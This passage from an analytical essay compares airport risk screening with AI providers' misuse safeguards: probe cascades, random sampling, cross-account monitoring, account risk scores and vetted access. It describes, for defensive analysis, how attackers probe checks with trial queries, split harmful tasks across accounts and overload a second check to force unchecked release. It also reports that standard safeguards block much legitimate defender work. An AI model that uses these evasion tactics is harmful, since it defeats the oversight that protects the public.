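One of the paper's examples sits almost exactly on this line. The first check examines 60% of applicants and mislabels 5% of the hostile ones as good. The second examines 50% of those labelled good and 90% of those labelled bad, and misses 5% of the hostile ones it sees. The chance of being caught is

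0.6 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9) × 0.95 = 50.2%

which is just enough to deter. If the first check examined 59% of applicants, the chance would be 49.3% and every hostile applicant would apply. Real attackers differ in what they want and what they believe, so the change would be more gradual in practice.

Deterrence also shortens the queue. In the example, 120 potential honest applicants and 10 hostile ones arrive per unit of time, and the first check can examine 50. The check has room for at most 73 honest applicants while the hostile ones apply, and 83 once they stop. As the screener tightens the policy, honest applications therefore fall because of the wait, jump when the hostile applicants give up, and then fall again. The model assumes that hostile applicants do not mind waiting, so delay alone drives away only honest ones.

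In *Security Screening Queues with Impatient Applicants*, Pala and Zhuang (2017) modeled applicants who join the queue and then leave it, using an online survey about US visa applications. They found that, depending on how impatient applicants are, authorities can do better by accounting for these departures when they set the policy.

Under the deterrence formula, if a successful answer is worth 100 times as much to an attacker as a lost account, the provider must catch 99% of attempts to deter them. The cascade in the earlier worked example catches 85.5%, which deters only attackers whose gain is less than about six times their loss. Retrying doesn't change this threshold if each attempt carries the same risk, because an attacker facing catch rate P can expect P/(1 − P) losses before one success. Screening can still stop most individual attempts, but to deter determined attackers, a provider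 has to increase what they lose when caught, for example by making banned accounts hard to replace.

When a programme offers easier treatment to trusted people, attackers must also decide whether to apply. Song and Zhuang (2018), in *Modeling Precheck Parallel Screening Process in the Face of Strategic Applicants*, studied a fast lane like PreCheck, the US programme that gives approved air passengers lighter screening. In their model, hostile people do not apply if the screening is strict enough or if they can use few enough of the programme's benefits. An AI provider that gives approved users stronger capabilities faces the same trade-off, and has to vet users more strictly the more their accounts can do.

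Fast lanes can also save resources. Bagchi and Paul (2014), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources in Airport Security*, found that a programme offering quicker screening to passengers who volunteer information can reduce the effect of a budget shortage. The saving is useful only if the fast lane is hard for attackers to enter.

### Random selection

Attackers can't use trial runs to learn how to avoid random selection, because going unflagged once doesn't help them predict the next draw. In Carnival Booth's calculation, the 2% of passengers selected at random account for the last percentage point of protection against a group that has found a way around the profile. Ports can randomly test a much larger share of trusted containers.

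An AI provider can send a random sample of the queries that pass its first check to the second check. In the earlier queueing example, 1,000 queries arrive each second, the first check escalates 55 and the second can handle 60. If the provider adds three random queries a second, each query that passes the first check has about a 0.3% chance of selection. This gives almost no protection against an attacker who needs only one answer. If an attacker needs 100 queries that pass the first check, the chance that at least one reaches the second is about 27%, and with 500 it is about 80%. The second check must still flag the query, which is harder if the two checks share the same weakness.

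The main burden on honest users is delay. The three extra queries raise the second check's load from 0.92 to 0.97, and the mean time there from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Wrongful refusals should rise by less than 1%, because the second check would rarely flag the ordinary queries in the random sample. A provider can avoid the delay by checking the sample after it has sent the answers. This suits long projects, which are the ones random selection works best against.

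The sample also has to be random. If staff exempt customers who complain, or software skips long conversations to save compute, attackers can find the exempt group the same way they would find a low score.

### Hiding which check an item received

An attacker learns less from trial runs if he can't tell whether he was selected for extra screening. Chakrabarti and Strauss proposed hiding selection wherever possible. This is easy for checked luggage, since passengers cannot see whether a bag goes through an ordinary x-ray machine or a slower, more detailed scanner. For passengers, they suggested a machine that combines a metal detector with an x-ray scanner, which an officer could discreetly switch on for selectees. This would save innocent selectees some embarrassment, but it would also x-ray them without their knowledge.

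Users who get an answer cannot see how many checks it passed, so an AI provider can hide most escalations, but delay can still reveal the second check. In the queueing example, the second check adds only 11 milliseconds to the average query, but 5% of escalated queries spend more than 0.6 seconds there. To make all but those slowest cases look like ordinary traffic, the provider would have to hold every answer for 0.6 seconds, more than 50 times the average delay the second check adds now. Few providers would accept that. Making the second check faster would make escalations harder to detect and also help honest users.

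Refusals are hard to hide, but a provider can leave out which rule or check caused one, so that an attacker learns only that the query failed. An honest researcher who receives the same vague message cannot tell whether to rephrase the question, appeal or apply for vetted access. Providers could give fuller explanations to users they have vetted, though newcomers would still get the vague message.

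Keeping the system's design secret burdens users less. Inside information helped the UK AI Security Institute defeat GPT-5's safeguards, and an ordinary attacker would not have had it. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses before attackers do, so a provider that relies on it should give independent testers access.

### Remembering flags and linking accounts

If screeners keep records, failed trials can count against the attacker. When an airport profile flags eight of a group's recruits for each one it lets through, the screeners have eight names on file. An AI provider can likewise look more closely at an account's later queries after refusing one.

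Users can split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent, which gives a check that sees only one question little to go on. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes judging a user's queries and answers together, which requires keeping a record of them. Attackers can respond by changing accounts, so the paper also recommends making disposable identities harder to obtain. Extra sign-up steps would also inconvenience honest newcomers, especially those who lack documents or have good reasons for privacy.

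Tracking an account's past flags mostly burdens specialists. Suppose a provider reviews any account with three refusals, and its system wrongly refuses one harmless query in 2,000. A typical user who sends 2,000 queries has about an 8% chance of reaching three refusals. A biologist who sends as many queries but triggers false alarms ten times as often has a chance above 99%. If the system catches 85.5% of an attacker's harmful queries, the attacker typically reaches three refusals after three or four attempts. The rule finds the attacker quickly, but it also sends nearly every biologist who uses the system this heavily to review.

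Letting old flags expire and measuring refusals as a share of all queries would make the rule fairer to heavy users, but it would also let patient attackers make more attempts before triggering it. A reasonable compromise is to use earlier flags to lower the threshold for escalation, so that a mistake leads to the biologist being delayed rather than losing the account.

Tracking queries by account does little to stop an attacker who has many accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), on attacks against image classifiers, makes this point about several older defences. It also warns that systems that detect similar queries may flag harmless ones, such as a series of stills from a security camera. A class of students who all ask a chatbot about the same homework could cause the same problem.

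*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that links activity across accounts in real time. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and the system groups it with related requests from other users. A language model reviews the evidence from several accounts only when a single request looks suspicious or a group has accumulated enough weaker signs, so about 99% of traffic is hardly delayed.

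The team hid simulated cyber attacks in harmless traffic. The table compares the linked system with a monitor that sees one conversation at a time. A campaign counts as caught if the system refuses any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with a refusal.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | System | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
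|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking helps in both cases, but the team found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real traffic contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A false positive rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 refusals per million harmless conversations, about 30 times the rate of Anthropic's probe cascade. At that rate, a link between accounts can justify a second check or a human review, but it can hardly justify a refusal.

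Six testers with full knowledge of how the system worked then attacked successive versions for two months. The system also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because the testers reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. The testers found that ambiguous examples could stay in the system's memory too long and cause many false alarms, so the team changed how the system stores and ranks evidence. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that judging similar queries as a group stopped or sharply reduced known automated attacks, but that attackers who adapted to the defence could still get past it.

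Linking accounts also reduces privacy. The provider has to compare conversations from unrelated people, and an honest user can come under suspicion because of what strangers asked. Short retention periods limit this harm, but they also let an attacker avoid detection without spreading queries over as long a time.

### A better check for everyone

Trial runs help attackers because some people or queries get a weaker check than others. Strengthening the weaker check reduces what attackers can gain from them. Chakrabarti and Strauss calculated that, with 8% randomly selected for the stricter check, raising the basic check's detection rate from 25% to 40% would raise total detection from 29% to 42.8%. Raising the stricter check's rate by the same 15 points would raise total detection only to 30.2%, because 92% of attackers never reach that check.

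Martonosi and Barnett reached a similar conclusion for a system with a profile. They guessed that the profile flags half of all attackers (h), that the basic check catches 20% (b) and that the stricter one catches 50% (s). The formula b + h(s − b) then gives an overall detection rate of 35%. To raise that rate by five percentage points, the airport could improve the basic check by five points, which would improve the stricter check equally because it includes the basic one. Alternatively, it could increase what the stricter check adds to the basic one by ten points, or improve the profile by about 17.

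Deterrence can double the benefit of catching more attackers. Suppose terrorists differ in the chance of success they require, spread evenly between 25% and 75%. If security catches 35% of attackers, an attack has a 65% chance of success, so 80% of terrorists will attempt one, and the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%. If security catches 40%, only 70% will attempt an attack, each with a 60% chance of success, and the overall chance falls to 42%. That is a drop of 10 percentage points, compared with 5 if every terrorist attacked regardless. Martonosi and Barnett stress that nobody knows the real values, so the example illustrates the effect but doesn't predict its size.

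A similar conclusion holds for an AI cascade whose first check only escalates, although the formula does not apply. If attackers have found wording that the first check catches only 30% of the time, raising that rate to 60% would double the system's detection of those attacks, provided the second check works equally well on the additional attacks escalated to it.

An AI provider can often improve its basic check by retraining a probe, which adds almost no computation, whereas a better basic check at an airport can mean a longer wait for everyone. The change barely affects honest users if the new probe catches more attacks at the same escalation rate. If it catches more only because the provider has lowered its threshold, more harmless queries are delayed by the second check. Unlike keeping a fixed profile, retraining can also make what attackers learned from earlier trials out of date.

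### Reserve capacity against deliberate overload

An attacker who can't get past the second check may try to overload it. In the queueing example, five extra escalated queries a second would bring its load to 1 while raising total traffic by only 0.5%. An ordinary query has a 5.5% chance of escalation, so a query that is certain to be escalated uses as much of the second check's capacity as about 18 ordinary ones. Total traffic would therefore give little warning of an attack, and a provider should monitor the escalation rate separately.

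Of the overload policies described earlier, releasing the excess unchecked helps this attacker most. If the provider refuses the excess instead, honest users get worse service, and the provider may come under pressure to loosen its checks. If it raises the first check's threshold, the attacker gains some control over that threshold. For the most severe harms, the provider can cap the threshold and refuse what it cannot check.

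Spare capacity makes all of these choices less frequent. Doubling the second check's capacity from 60 to 120 queries a second would let it absorb 60 extra queries a second with the same mean time of 0.2 seconds. On ordinary days, its load would fall to 0.46 and the mean time to about 0.015 seconds, so honest users would also wait less, though they would pay higher prices if the provider passed on the cost. With a probe as the first check, that cost is probably modest, because the whole cascade needs little computation. A provider with a more expensive second check would have to justify paying for machines that are idle most of the time.

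Limiting each account's escalated queries is cheaper. If each account can send one query a minute to the second check, an attacker needs 300 accounts to add five queries a second. This limit would also slow down a virologist if a topic filter escalates nearly all their questions, so the provider would need a higher limit for vetted users.

The provider can also reserve part of the second check's capacity for established accounts, so that an attack from new accounts doesn't hold up their queries. As with separate regional pools, splitting the capacity makes waits longer at normal times. During an attack, honest new users would share a queue with the attacker and face most of the delay.

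## How risk scoring of air passengers has performed

The airport models described so far rely on assumptions about how well a risk score identifies attackers. The United States has scored or sorted air passengers since the late 1990s, which provides a long record to check those assumptions against. That record contains a fair amount of information about the innocent people the programmes selected, but very little about the attackers they would have caught.

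| Programme | In use | Basis for selection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS, later CAPPS | From the late 1990s | Booking records | Scanning or matching of checked bags |
| CAPPS II | Abandoned in 2004 | Identity data and secret government databases | A closer search or a call to the police |
| Behaviour detection | Widely from 2007 | Signs of stress, fear or deception | Questions and a search |
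| Secure Flight | From 2009 | Watch lists, later also risk criteria | A closer search or no boarding pass |
| PreCheck | From 2011 | Lists of approved travellers and travel data | Lighter screening |
| Quiet Skies | 2012 to 2025 | Signs of higher risk in passengers unknown to the authorities | A closer search, later also observation in flight |

### CAPPS and the September 11 hijackers

Northwest Airlines developed the first passenger risk-scoring system in 1996, according to *Passenger Profiling*, a history by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. It was a stopgap until airports could scan all checked bags for explosives, and it used only what passengers told the airline, including how they paid. Every US airline had to use it by the end of 1998. A year later, the National Research Council panel judged that it appeared effective, although nobody had a way to quantify this and most airline officials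 thought it was too soon to tell.

On September 11, 2001, the system selected ten of the 19 hijackers, according to the *Notes* in the 9/11 Commission's report. It selected nine of the ten hijackers on the two American Airlines flights and one of the nine on the United Airlines flights. The Commission thought that Mohamed Atta, who led the attacks, was probably selected at random.

Even a score that picked out all 19 of the 9/11 hijackers would not have stopped them, because selection affected only checked bags. The 9/11 Commission found that three other hijackers on Atta's flight were selected in Boston, but they went through the same checkpoint metal detector and x-ray as everyone else. The hijackers did not need a bomb in the hold, and flight attendants on that plane reported knives and stabbings. The Commission's *Staff Statement 3* calls checked-baggage screening "not relevant to the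 9/11 plot".

Matching bags to passengers had a further weakness, which the National Research Council had pointed out in 1999: it would not work against a suicide bomber. It relies on bombers being unwilling to board a plane with their own bomb.

The attacks also provide a rare but rough measure of the score's accuracy. Ten of the 19 hijackers (53%) were selected, while the system selected 3 to 8% of passengers overall. But the score did not produce all ten selections. CBS News' *Hijackers Aroused Suspicion*, which reported an earlier count of nine, attributed six selections to the computer, two to irregular identity documents and one to travelling with another suspect. The computer's six are 32% of the hijackers, still about 4 to 11 times the rate for ordinary passengers. However, the hijackers travelled in four teams whose members had similar bookings, so they are closer to four independent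 cases than to 19.

### CAPPS II

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two months after the attacks, and the new agency planned a much more ambitious score. *The Five Problems With CAPPS II*, a critique by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the August 2003 plan. Airlines would send TSA each passenger's name, address, phone number and date of birth. Commercial data companies would estimate whether these details belonged to a real person, and TSA would then calculate a risk score from government databases that it did not intend to name. Passengers rated green would go through ordinary screening, those rated yellow would be searched more closely, and those rated red could be arrested.

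The ACLU argued that a terrorist could defeat the system with a stolen identity and a forged driving licence, since the score would then describe an innocent person. It also calculated that a system with 99.9% accuracy would make about a million mistakes a year if it checked a billion passenger transactions. CAPPS selected more people than that, between 18 and 48 million (3 to 8% of 600 million passengers). But selection by CAPPS meant having a suitcase scanned, while a mistaken red score could lead to arrest.

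Passengers would have had little chance to correct a mistake. They could have asked to see the data the airline had passed on, but not the sources behind the score. The ACLU also expected the commercial data to be less accurate for Black and Hispanic Americans, who move house more often on average.

Delta Air Lines pulled out of a planned test of CAPPS II after public opposition, and in July 2004 Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge reportedly said the project was dead. TSA's acting head acknowledged that the program's intrusion on privacy had contributed to the decision to reconsider it. CAPPS II never went into service, so its accuracy remains unknown.

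### Secure Flight and redress

TSA replaced it with Secure Flight, which began with the simpler task of finding passengers already on a government watch list. GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) describes the steps. The airline sends each passenger's full name, gender and date of birth, and a computer picks out possible matches. Analysts review these by hand, using other data to rule out people who merely resemble someone on a list. A passenger who still seems to match the No Fly List cannot get a boarding pass unless staff resolve the match at the airport. One who matches the Selectee List gets a pat-down, and officers either search the passenger's belongings or test them for traces of explosives.

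Watch lists cannot identify an attacker the government has never heard of. After an attempted attack on a US-bound flight in December 2009, TSA began using risk criteria to select additional passengers who might not be on any list, which made Secure Flight partly a scoring system.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (September 2017), a review of six security measures, reports that TSA's passenger vetting system vetted all of the more than 816 million passenger records it received in fiscal year 2015. This figure measures coverage rather than accuracy. TSA had no way to measure how many listed people the system missed, though it had hired a contractor to study the question. In 2014, TSA lacked reliable records even of the misses it knew about. According to later GAO testimony, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since developed a way to document them. Checkpoint screeners also made errors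 in carrying out the system's decisions, and TSA had no process for finding the causes.

As in a cascade of AI checks, these rates multiply. If half of all attackers are on a list, the computer matches 98% of those, and checkpoint staff treat 98% of the matches correctly, the system treats 48% of attackers correctly. Better matching and better-trained staff could add at most two percentage points. The share of attackers on the lists, which nobody can measure, matters far more.

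The errors travellers notice are false matches. EPIC cites a 2006 government report that more than 30,000 people had been mistakenly linked to names on terrorist watch lists, at borders and traffic stops as well as airports. The lists had grown from 75,000 names in 2003 to 325,000.

People in this position can apply to DHS's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. The program puts those it clears on a Cleared List and gives each of them a redress number. They have to give this number whenever they book a flight so that the computer can dismiss the false match.

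This suits a traveller who shares a name with a suspect. It is less suited to someone selected by a risk rule, because the system has identified that person correctly and any mistake would be in the rule. The traveller would need to know the rule to contest it, and TSA keeps such criteria secret so that attackers cannot avoid them.

### Behaviour detection

TSA also had officers watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. Its programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), assigned points to each sign. Officers searched and informally questioned passengers who reached a threshold, which took 13 minutes on average. If passengers reached a higher threshold, or officers found something such as a forged document, the officers called the police. By 2012 TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports and was spending about $200 million a year on them.

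GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined whether such signs reveal deception and whether officers interpret them consistently. It reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, in which people relying on behaviour identified deception 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One of the four found that training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. An observer who is right 54% of the time about both liars and honest people is only 1.17 times as likely to flag a liar as an honest person (0.54/0.46). In the worked AI example, the first check was 17 times as likely to escalate a harmful query as a harmless one.

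Officers also differed in how often they referred passengers for a search. Among 2,199 officers at 49 airports, the rate ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers were involved in no referrals in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than any other factor GAO examined. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently.

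Over those two years, officers at the 49 airports referred about 61,000 passengers for a search. They called the police for about 8,700 of them, and the police arrested 365. The 99.4% of referred passengers who were not arrested spent about 13,000 hours in total being searched and questioned. TSA's database listed grounds for arrest that included drugs, immigration offences and outstanding warrants, but it had no category for terrorism. TSA officials said that other agencies rarely, if ever, told them whether a referral had involved terrorism.

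GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until TSA had scientific evidence for it. DHS refused, arguing that the published research did not reflect airport conditions and that unpublished studies supported the method. GAO replied that it had considered the studies DHS supplied, and that the published research included high-stakes cases such as a police interview with an accused murderer. TSA still needed evidence that the method worked, because reasonable doubt about whether laboratory lies resemble an attacker's fear only weakens the evidence against it.

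TSA then revised its list of signs and cited 178 sources in support. A July 2017 GAO audit, also titled *Aviation Security*, found that 175 of them gave no valid evidence for the signs they were cited for. Most of these were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. TSA had valid evidence for eight of its 36 signs. By then it had begun to move the officers into ordinary checkpoint jobs, such as checking travel documents.

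### Claims of bias

Officers who rely on vague signs may end up judging appearance. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, where security staff questioned a larger share of passengers selected for their behaviour than of those selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the original result came more from profiling than from observing behaviour.

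Investigations into profiling at three American airports had mixed results. At Newark, an internal inquiry concluded that limited profiling had occurred at one manager's direction, and TSA fired the manager. Investigators in Honolulu found no evidence of profiling. In Boston, the department's inspector general found no sign that officers had profiled by race to meet quotas, but found evidence of "appearance profiling". Five of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said profiling was happening at their airport, and seven others contacted the auditors to report it.

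GAO could not test these claims statistically because the referral database had no field for race or gender. In the 1990s, the Justice Department had cleared CAPS of discriminating by race, sex or religion, but it recommended periodic reviews because a neutral design can still have unequal effects. Such reviews require data on who gets selected and on who flies.

### PreCheck and Quiet Skies

In PreCheck, TSA uses information about passengers to decide who needs less screening. Members keep their shoes, belts and light jackets on, and typically walk through a metal detector. TSA admits passengers from several lists of preapproved travellers. It also calculates a score from travel data that can classify a passenger as low-risk for a single flight, so a passenger can get the lighter check without an application and a background check.

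The faster lanes save time only when staff are available to open them. TSA's behaviour officers, who looked for suspicious passengers, could have been running lanes instead. In 2016 Congress told TSA to use them for ordinary screening, particularly to keep PreCheck lanes open.

TSA started its Quiet Skies programme in 2012, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. The programme gave closer screening to certain unknown passengers who might pose a higher risk. In 2018 TSA extended it, and federal air marshals began watching these passengers in airports and on flights. An audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2020) found that TSA had set no performance goals or measures for the programme and had not always followed its own guidance.

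Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies on June 5, 2025. She said that the programme had cost about $200 million a year without stopping a single terrorist attack, and accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents (Washington Examiner, 2025). In the *Opening Statement* for a Senate hearing, Paul (2025) said that the people under surveillance had included a member of Congress and decorated military personnel. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, denied that the programme had been politicised (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025).

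The political charge remains in dispute, but nobody disputes that the programme lacked performance measures, which left TSA with little to offer in defence of the programme.

### Measuring accuracy when attackers are so rare

Quiet Skies never stopped an attack, but this is only weak evidence against it. If no attacker flew during its 13 years, even a perfect programme would have stopped none. If two attackers flew and the programme had a 50% chance of stopping each, there was still a 25% chance that it would stop neither.

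As with AI queries, the detection rate is harder to estimate than the false positive rate. Measuring it to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence requires data on about 100 attackers. At the National Research Council's assumed rate of one bombing every ten years, collecting that data would take about 1,000 years. Even if the 19 hijackers had been independent cases, the selection of ten of them would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 29% to 76%.

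Agencies therefore use substitutes, such as covert tests in which people posing as passengers try to get a weapon or a fake bomb through security. TSA runs about 12,000 of these tests a year. When an outside contractor repeated tests that local TSA staff had been running, screeners did worse, so the local results had probably been too favourable. Teams from TSA headquarters now run about a third of the tests. Covert tests can show how well screeners find hidden objects, but they reveal little about how well a risk score works, because the score depends on a person's history and a tester has either their own or one that the agency invented.

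Evaluators can also test screening on other offences, since smugglers and people with forged documents are more common than terrorists. A 2011 DHS study of behaviour detection did this, counting passengers as high-risk if they had forged documents or serious prohibited items, or if the police arrested them. JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Defense Department, had warned in 2008 against assuming that methods which work on drug smugglers also work on terrorists. A smuggler may fear a search that a suicide attacker has prepared for, and someone with an outstanding warrant may be nervous around any uniformed officer.

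A random control group can show whether selection does better than chance. In the same study, officers searched 23,265 passengers they chose for their behaviour and 71,589 chosen at random. Behaviour detection was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the offence. GAO found that the two groups had not received the same treatment, which weakens this evidence.

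The problem is clearest in the arrest figures. Whether police were called depended on a passenger's total points, and passengers selected for their behaviour already had the points that led to their selection when the search began. Suppose passengers are searched at 5 points and the police are called at 8. A passenger selected for behaviour then needs only 3 more points, while one selected at random may need all 8. The police would see and arrest more of the passengers selected for behaviour, even if both groups contained the same share of offenders.

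The officers also knew how each passenger had been selected, so they may have searched the random group less carefully. Some passengers in that group were not chosen at random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger at that place in the line, and local officials elsewhere excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. The timing also differed, with 61% of the random searches and 33% of the others taking place between July and September 2010.

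In a sound test of a risk score, one team would select the passengers and another would search them without knowing why they had been selected, applying the same rules for calling the police to everyone. The test would be fairly cheap and could reveal that the score does no better than chance at finding ordinary offences, but it could not show how well the score finds terrorists.

Deterrence is even harder to measure. GAO found in 2017 that TSA had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its measures, including air marshals, who cost about $800 million a year. Researchers at a centre funded by DHS suggested letting covert testers choose how to attack, to see which measures they try to avoid.

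### How far to rely on the score

There is little evidence that the scores are accurate, so it matters how much of the security system depends on them. Arnold Barnett, an operations researcher at MIT, argued in 2004 that CAPPS II should be one component of aviation security and not its centrepiece. Using a score to search some passengers more closely cannot reduce detection if everyone else still gets the same check as before. But if the airport trusts the score enough to weaken the check for people with low scores, an attacker with a stolen identity, or one who has made the trial trips described in *Carnival Booth*, faces less security than before.

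Supporters of risk-based screening can reply that a score is useful even if it never picks out an attacker. Most passengers are harmless, and an airport that can confidently identify many of them can spend its time on the rest, which is the idea behind PreCheck.

Suppose an airport's standard check takes 60 seconds of staff time per passenger and catches 50% of attackers, while a lighter check takes 30 seconds and catches 40%. If the airport moves 40% of passengers to the lighter check, it saves a fifth of the staff time it spends on checks.

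| Share of attackers who get the lighter check | Detection if the airport keeps the saved time | Detection the standard check needs to restore 50% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the score is worthless) | 46% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 49% | 51.1% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

If the airport uses the saved time to check the remaining passengers, each gets 20 more seconds. With a score no better than chance, those seconds would have to raise the standard check's detection rate by 6.7 points to match checking everyone equally. They would add exactly that much if each extra second helped as much as the one before. Each probably helps less, so the airport would do better to check everyone equally. With a score that keeps 90% of attackers out of the fast lane, the extra time needs to add only 1.1 points, which is much more plausible.

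The reply is therefore right about the time saved, which also shortens the queue for everyone. But its argument depends on a score that contains real information about attackers, even if nobody uses the score to accuse anyone. When 40% of passengers and only 10% of attackers go to the fast lane, the remaining passengers are on average 1.5 times as risky as passengers overall. The saving is also safer if the fast lane keeps a real check, even a lighter one. Sending 10% of attackers through the lighter check lowers overall detection from 50% to 49%, but sending them through with no check would lower it to 45%.

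## Risk scoring of accounts and vetted access at AI providers

An AI provider can score accounts as well as queries, because it can see everything an account asks, often daily for months. It can then use the account's score to decide how closely to check each query. Airline passenger scores draw on booking records and lists instead, because most people fly only a few times a year.

### What goes into an account score

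Earlier flags are the simplest evidence of an account's risk, and patterns across conversations can add to that evidence. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow.

A verified identity is only weak evidence of good intent, but it makes a banned account harder to replace and gives investigators a name. If users also state their purpose, the provider can compare their queries with it. If a hospital's security team starts probing another company's servers, the provider has a reason to look more closely, even if each request resembles ordinary security work.

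### How the account changes the threshold

Bayes' rule combines what the provider knows about the account with the score of the query:

odds that the query is harmful = prior odds for the account × likelihood ratio of the query's score

The prior odds are the odds that a query is harmful, estimated before anyone has looked at it. Suppose three accounts send the same question about growing a virus, and the question gets a score that is 100 times as common among harmful queries as among harmless ones.

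The ordinary account's prior is the base rate from the earlier example, 1 harmful query in 100,000. The provider has refused one query from the second account. Only 1.7% of refusals in that example were correct, so this account has about a 1.7% chance of belonging to an attacker. If a tenth of an attacker's queries are harmful, the prior for the account's next query is about 1 in 600. The third account belongs to a vetted researcher and has an assumed prior of 1 in 2 million. Under the three-band rule, with the same losses as before, the provider should pass a query if its chance of harm is below about 1 in 9,000, block it above about 9%, and escalate it in between.

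| Account | Chance that this query is harmful | Best action | Likelihood ratio needed to escalate | Likelihood ratio needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted | 1 in 20,000 | Pass | 222 | 198,000 |
| Ordinary | 1 in 1,000 | Escalate | 11 | 9,900 |
| One earlier refusal | 1 in 7 | Block | 0.07 | 59 |

When three people send the same query, the provider should take a different action for each. It should escalate almost everything from the account with an earlier refusal, including queries whose scores are ten times as common among harmless queries as among harmful ones.

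That is harsh, because about 98% of accounts with one refusal are innocent. The calculation also treats the earlier refusal and the new score as independent evidence, which is wrong for a virologist, whose work causes both. Suppose 10% of harmful queries and 0.1% of harmless ones get this score, a ratio of 100. If 5% of a virologist's harmless queries get it, the ratio for this user is only 2. Even with the 1 in 600 prior, the chance that the query is harmful is then about 1 in 300, so the provider should escalate it instead of blocking it. The earlier refusal is also weaker evidence, for the same reason. Confirming a user's stated purpose is useful mainly because it explains why they keep asking alarming questions.

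A provider should still escalate some queries when the prior is low. If a missed query could do 100 times as much damage as assumed here, the provider should escalate once the chance of harm reaches about 1 in 900,000, and the vetted researcher's question would then go to the second check.

### How OpenAI treats accounts it rates as higher risk

OpenAI uses account risk ratings to adjust both the model's behaviour and the checks around it. It trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work (work that can serve both defence and attack) that it would do for an ordinary user. OpenAI trained a similar boundary for biology, and with that boundary on, Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 on the company's measure of safe responses.

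In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that its monitors consider more context for high-risk users, and that it has improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. These measures supplement the probes that can pause an answer and the offline detection that runs afterwards.

When an account reaches a set risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Reviewers look for malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. The company can then

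- monitor the account more closely,
- move it to a stricter blocking configuration,
- prompt the user to apply for vetted access,
- cut off the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or
- suspend or ban the account.

The milder steps suit weak evidence, such as a single refusal. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where attackers and defenders do similar things, and gives this as its reason for expanding vetted access.

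### What vetted users must show and what they get

Vetted access resembles a trusted-traveller lane such as PreCheck in that approved users face looser checks. It also gives them capabilities that other users lack, so a place in the programme is more useful to an attacker.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak initiative, is open to organisations and individuals. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass a government ID check and a bank-style know-your-customer check. On its application form for organisations, OpenAI asks for the professional use case and says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. A separate programme for biology research accepts only organisations, and OpenAI reviews the institution and its planned use.

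The cyber programme greatly expands what Astra will do. Under standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a software flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For red-teaming, in which testers simulate an attack, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of requests outside the programme's intended scope. The low completion rates under standard safeguards also mean that defenders without vetted access cannot use the model for much of their legitimate exploit and red-teaming work.

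Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security work, which cover Mythos and some of the company's other models:

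| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; business registration for organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of offensive security work, such as certifications, an accreditation or a redacted test report | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
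| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program covers biology.

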